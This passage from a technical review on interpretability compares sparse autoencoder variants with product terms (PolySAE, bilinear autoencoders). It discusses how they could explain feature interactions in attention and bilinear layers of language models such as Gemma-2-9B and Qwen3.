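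Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder direction with the model's input tokens and its decoder direction with the output tokens. They called a feature "semantic" if its top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and clearly stood out from the others. By the output measure, about 26% of features in an average layer of Gemma-2-9B were semantic, though this share ranged from 10% to 51% when they made the thresholds stricter or looser. The labels still predicted the effect of removing a feature. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing a matched control feature changed it by less than 0.05.

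The other part does capture pairs. Liu and Deng calculated m_ij for every pair of features in one layer's dictionary, using each attention head in the next layer. For each query feature, they then applied a softmax across the whole dictionary, as if attention were divided among all possible key features. They called a feature a *query specialist* if its ten highest-scoring keys received more than 95% of this attention in at least one head. On average, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B met this test, compared with 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

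These percentages describe an artificial competition, because real tokens compete with other tokens that each contain many features, and the formula leaves out position. Liu and Deng also normalise each decoder direction separately, as if its feature were the only thing in the token's vector. This makes the feature's contribution larger than it would be in a real mixture, and larger scores make the softmax more concentrated. They found that features ranked similarly with and without this normalisation (average rank correlations in Gemma-2-9B were 0.88 or higher), but this does not show that the percentages are realistic.

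Their interventions still show that the calculation picks out features that affect attention. They removed a query specialist from a token and measured how much the attention weights changed in the predicted head. Across the layers they tested in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the typical change was at least 43 times as large as for a control feature with a decoder direction of similar length.

These experiments remove one feature at a time, so they do not test the entries for individual pairs. Testing an entry would require removing feature i from the current token and feature j from the other token, separately and together, and taking the double difference in the score. With normalisation held fixed, the result should equal m_ij z_i z′_j, adjusted for the distance between the tokens.

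The account has no corresponding table for Gemma's MLP layers. These are gated with GELU, so the joint effect of two input features can still depend on the rest of the token's vector. Liu and Deng's scores can therefore help explain why a head in Gemma connects "not" with an earlier "bad", but not how an MLP layer combines the two once they are in the same vector.

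## Autoencoders with interaction terms of their own

An ordinary SAE rebuilds a vector by adding features, while a bilinear layer responds to products of features. *PolySAE* illustrates the mismatch with the word "Starbucks", whose meaning is not the sum of "star" and "coffee". An ordinary SAE can describe the word with those two features, but then the company gets the same description as any text involving both stars and coffee. It can instead store "Starbucks" as one compound feature, but this hides the parts.

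The blue-square example showed how a compound feature can turn an AND into a self-interaction. The distortion is worse if the compound has a direction of its own. Suppose the layer's input is

x = z₁s + z₂c + z₁z₂b,

where s, c and b are orthogonal unit directions for "star", "coffee" and the brand, and z₁ and z₂ are the activations of "star" and "coffee". An SAE with one feature per direction reconstructs x perfectly, with z₁z₂ as the activation of the brand feature. Now let the score of an output feature be the square of the input along b, so that Q = bbᵀ. The table has a single nonzero entry, the brand feature's self-interaction, and the entry for "star" and "coffee" is zero. Yet the score is z₁²z₂², which is zero unless both are active. The table describes this layer correctly, but the combination happened earlier, and the SAE lists its result as an unrelated feature.

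An autoencoder with product terms could represent such combinations. Researchers have added these terms to either the decoder or the encoder, with quite different results.

### Products in the decoder

PolySAE keeps the linear encoder of an ordinary SAE and extends the decoder to

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i z_i d_i + λ₂ Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j g_ij + λ₃ Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k z_i z_j z_k g_ijk.

Here b_dec is the usual offset, g_ij is the vector that the decoder adds when features i and j are both active, and g_ijk does the same for three features. Training also sets λ₂ and λ₃, the strengths of the pair and triple terms. If both are zero, the result is an ordinary SAE.

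With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, so learning a separate vector for each would take far too many parameters. PolySAE instead gives each feature a short vector u_i and computes g_ij = C(u_i ⊙ u_j), where the matrix C is the same for all pairs. The pair term is then a small bilinear layer inside the decoder, with W = V and one hidden unit for each entry of u_i. The version for GPT-2 Small has 64 of these units, and the others have 128. The triple terms work the same way.

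This saves a lot of memory but restricts what the pair terms can express. A single product needs two hidden units, as in the toy layer, so 64 units can represent only 32 products that share no units. PolySAE also keeps the columns of the matrix of u_i's orthonormal, so the pair interactions for every output direction have the same 64 eigenvectors and differ only in their eigenvalues. In a trained bilinear layer, each output feature can have its own eigenvectors.

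*PolySAE* compares the design with ordinary SAEs on the residual streams of four language models, using 64 active features and three ways of enforcing sparsity. One test classifies texts by properties such as topic, language or sentiment, using only the single most informative feature. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, measures how well this works. These are the results with TopK:

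| Model | F1, ordinary SAE | F1, PolySAE | Squared error, ordinary SAE | Squared error, PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 1.59 | 1.65 |

F1 rose in all 12 combinations of model and sparsity method, by about 8 points on average. For the same features, the distance between the activations of different classes was typically 2 to 10 times as large, although that distance depends on the activations' scale.

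The squared reconstruction error rose in seven of the 12 combinations and fell in only three, which is surprising because the decoder includes the ordinary one as a special case. The better F1 scores come from the individual features, which the product terms can affect only through training. The orthogonality constraint might also have contributed to these scores, since it raised F1 on GPT-2 from 75.0 to 77.9 when added to a decoder that already had products. A decoder with the same constraint and no products would be a useful control.

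Products also played only a small role in a related design. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a network to predict an SAE's reconstruction error in OpenLLaMA-3B from the SAE's own features. The network reduced the error by 23%, but a linear term supplied 95.5% of the correction and products of pairs only 4.5%. Still, when Claflin fixed one feature derived from the products at different values, the scores of formal and emotional words changed non-additively (p = 0.027). This was the most sensitive of 7,500 such features, so the result needs replication.

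#### Composition or co-occurrence?

Features that often appear together might get strong product terms just because they are common. To check this, *PolySAE* compares the size of each pair's vector g_ij with how often the two features are active on the same token, across a million web texts. The correlation is only 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance of two features' activations correlates at 0.82 with the same counts.

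The correlation of 0.06 makes it unlikely that the decoder merely copies frequencies. But random interactions would also have a correlation near zero, so this result does not show that the interactions represent composition. The contrast with the 0.82 for covariance adds little evidence, because covariance already measures how features vary together.

The examples are better evidence. The "star" feature interacts strongly with "coffee" on "Starbucks", "genetic" interacts with "mod" in "genetically-modified", and "business" interacts with "man" in "businessman". To go beyond selected cases, the researchers found 292,361 pairs with a non-negligible interaction. For 70,000 of them, GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly example texts matched the concept that the two features would form together. About 12% of the rated pairs scored above 0.9.

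But both features were active in every example text, so a pair such as "Canada" and "oil" could score well even if its interaction were weak. The 12% would be more informative if compared with the rate for pairs that are often active together but barely interact.

The researchers also steered GPT-2 towards 27 compound concepts. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", while the ordinary SAE's directions gave "Trans Mountain". PolySAE's directions worked better for 21 of the 27 concepts. *PolySAE* presents this as evidence that the learned interactions steer the model, but the experiment added only d_i + d_j, the two features' ordinary decoder directions, and left out g_ij. The results suggest that PolySAE learns better single features, but the interactions still need a causal test.

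### Products in the encoder

A bilinear autoencoder puts the multiplication at the start. Each of its dictionary entries, called latents, has the value

z_j = (l_j·x)(r_j·x),

where l_j and r_j are two trained directions. This is the same formula as for a hidden unit in a bilinear layer. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, train these latents to reconstruct the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every two entries of x, instead of x itself. For x = (2, 3), the matrix has rows (4, 6) and (6, 9). The input (−2, −3) gives the same matrix, so the overall sign of x is lost, but (2, −3) gives a different one.

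The reconstruction is Σ_j z_j l_j r_jᵀ, a plain weighted sum of one matrix per latent. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, xxᵀ has about a million entries. Training avoids writing them out because the squared size of the reconstruction is

Σ_i Σ_j z_i z_j (l_i·l_j)(r_i·r_j),

and the other terms of the error are just as simple.

The autoencoder has no ReLU or TopK, so latents can be negative and are rarely exactly zero. A penalty instead encourages each latent to be large on a few tokens and small on the rest. When Dooms and Gauderis tried TopK, they needed more than 500 active latents for competitive reconstruction, compared with 30 active features in the SAEs of Pearce and colleagues. Explaining a single token could therefore require listing many latents.

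Dooms and Gauderis wanted to find concepts that do not lie along a single direction. They trained an autoencoder on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, combined latents that interacted strongly, and plotted the model's activations in the three most important directions of each combination. The first digits of years formed an off-centre circle in one plot, but verb negation looked like an ordinary direction. Of about 50 combinations they inspected, roughly half had some structure that a straight line would not capture.

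Autoencoders trained from different random seeds were over 99% similar in how they reconstructed xxᵀ. Individual latents are much less consistent, and they can also mix concepts. Dooms and Gauderis show the first few latents in the dictionary to avoid cherry-picking, and one of these responded to words like "world" and "global" at one end of its range and to "believe" and "think" at the other.

In a 2026 follow-up, Dooms and colleagues allow a latent to be any quadratic function, z_i = xᵀW_i x, and compare three versions on Qwen 3.5 0.8B. An *atomic* latent is the square of one dot product. A *composite* latent is a weighted sum of a few such products from a shared pool. A *quadratic* latent can use the whole pool. In every layer they tested, quadratic latents reconstructed xxᵀ best and atomic latents worst. Composite latents seem the most useful compromise, because five dimensions captured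 most of them well, while quadratic latents usually spread over many dimensions.

Some composite latents make fine distinctions. One separates uses of "in" by whether a time or a place follows, and another arranges mentions of "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. The labels and plots are suggestive, but both papers leave causal tests to future work, so it is unknown whether the model uses these shapes.

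The signs of atomic latents would be a problem for the negation circuit, because the not-good and not-bad features point in nearly opposite directions and squaring the dot product with either one gives almost the same result. A latent that multiplies dot products with two different directions can distinguish the two features if the second dot product has a known sign, but the training objective doesn't require this.

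### Interactions in representation and in computation

A PolySAE interaction indicates that the model's activations tend to contain something extra when two features are active together. A bilinear latent describes which directions vary together in the activations. By contrast, an entry in a bilinear layer's table is a coefficient that the layer itself uses to compute its output.

Either of the two kinds of interaction can occur without the other. The toy layer for "not bad" multiplies the two features, but its input is just the sum of "not" and "bad", so a PolySAE trained on that input would not need a product to reconstruct it. Conversely, if "Starbucks" is a single token, the model can look up a vector for the brand without multiplying "star" by "coffee", but PolySAE may still describe that vector best with a product.

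Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, similarly distinguish an explanation that only reproduces a model's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the model's. They warn that an explanation based only on behaviour covers "what the model does, not how it is done". In the same way, a decoder can reconstruct activations accurately using multiplications that the model never performs.

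### Reading a bilinear layer with these dictionaries

Nobody seems to have used either kind of autoencoder to interpret the weights of a bilinear layer. *PolySAE* covers only models with ordinary or gated MLP layers, and Dooms and Gauderis list tracing features through several layers as future work. In August 2026, Tarasov and colleagues counted only three substantive works in the wider field of applying tensor methods to interpretability.

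The algebra is straightforward, though. For a PolySAE on the layer's input, leave out the offset and the triple terms and absorb λ₂ into the vectors g_ij. Substituting the decoder into xᵀQx then gives

Σ z_i z_j (d_iᵀQd_j) + 2 Σ z_i z_j z_k (d_iᵀQg_jk) + Σ z_i z_j z_k z_m (g_ijᵀQg_km),

with each sum running over all its indices. The first sum is the ordinary interaction table. The others contain products of three and four features, because the layer multiplies a vector that already contains products. In the "Starbucks" example, the last sum gives z₁²z₂², so the dependence on "star" and "coffee" becomes visible. Including the triple terms would raise the highest degree to six. On the output side nothing changes, since PolySAE's encoder is linear and each output feature still has a single direction e_o.

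A bilinear autoencoder on the layer's input makes the formula simpler. The output xᵀQx is the sum of the entries of Q multiplied by the matching entries of xxᵀ, and the autoencoder reconstructs xxᵀ as a weighted sum. Substituting one into the other gives

xᵀQx ≈ Σ_j z_j (l_jᵀQr_j).

Each latent has one coefficient, so the interactions form a list instead of a table of latent pairs. In the toy layer, latents that square "not" or "bad" alone have a coefficient of zero, while a latent that multiplies the two has a nonzero one.

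The drawback is that the list can contain only products the autoencoder learned in advance. A dictionary of 2,048 features has 2.1 million pairs, far more than the 16,384 latents that Dooms and Gauderis used, and training favours products that help reconstruct xxᵀ, whether or not the layer uses them. A product that is important to the layer could be missing because it accounts for little of the input.

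Fourth-degree terms return if the bilinear autoencoder describes the layer's output y. A latent there has the value

(u₁·y)(u₂·y) = (xᵀQ₁x)(xᵀQ₂x),

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the interaction matrices for the directions u₁ and u₂. If an ordinary SAE with 30 active features describes the input, multiplying this out gives up to 40,920 distinct products of four features, compared with 465 products for an ordinary output feature. If a bilinear autoencoder describes the input as well, the formula contains products of two input latents, each of which is already quadratic in x.

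It would be better to compute an ordinary interaction table for each of u₁ and u₂ and then multiply the two scores, instead of expanding their product. This takes little computation, but a person would still have to understand both tables and how their scores combine. Adding attention makes the degrees grow faster. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that a bilinear attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5, so a bilinear MLP layer applied directly to its output would have degree 10.

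The negation circuit would be a good place to try the simpler, input-side version, because the two large eigenvectors of the not-good feature's matrix already give the two directions that layer 4 multiplies. If a bilinear autoencoder trained on that layer's input learned a latent with nearly the same two directions, the product would be a regular part of the model's activations as well as something the layer computes. If no latent came close, that would be an example, in a trained model, of a layer using a product that isn't a regular part of its input activations.
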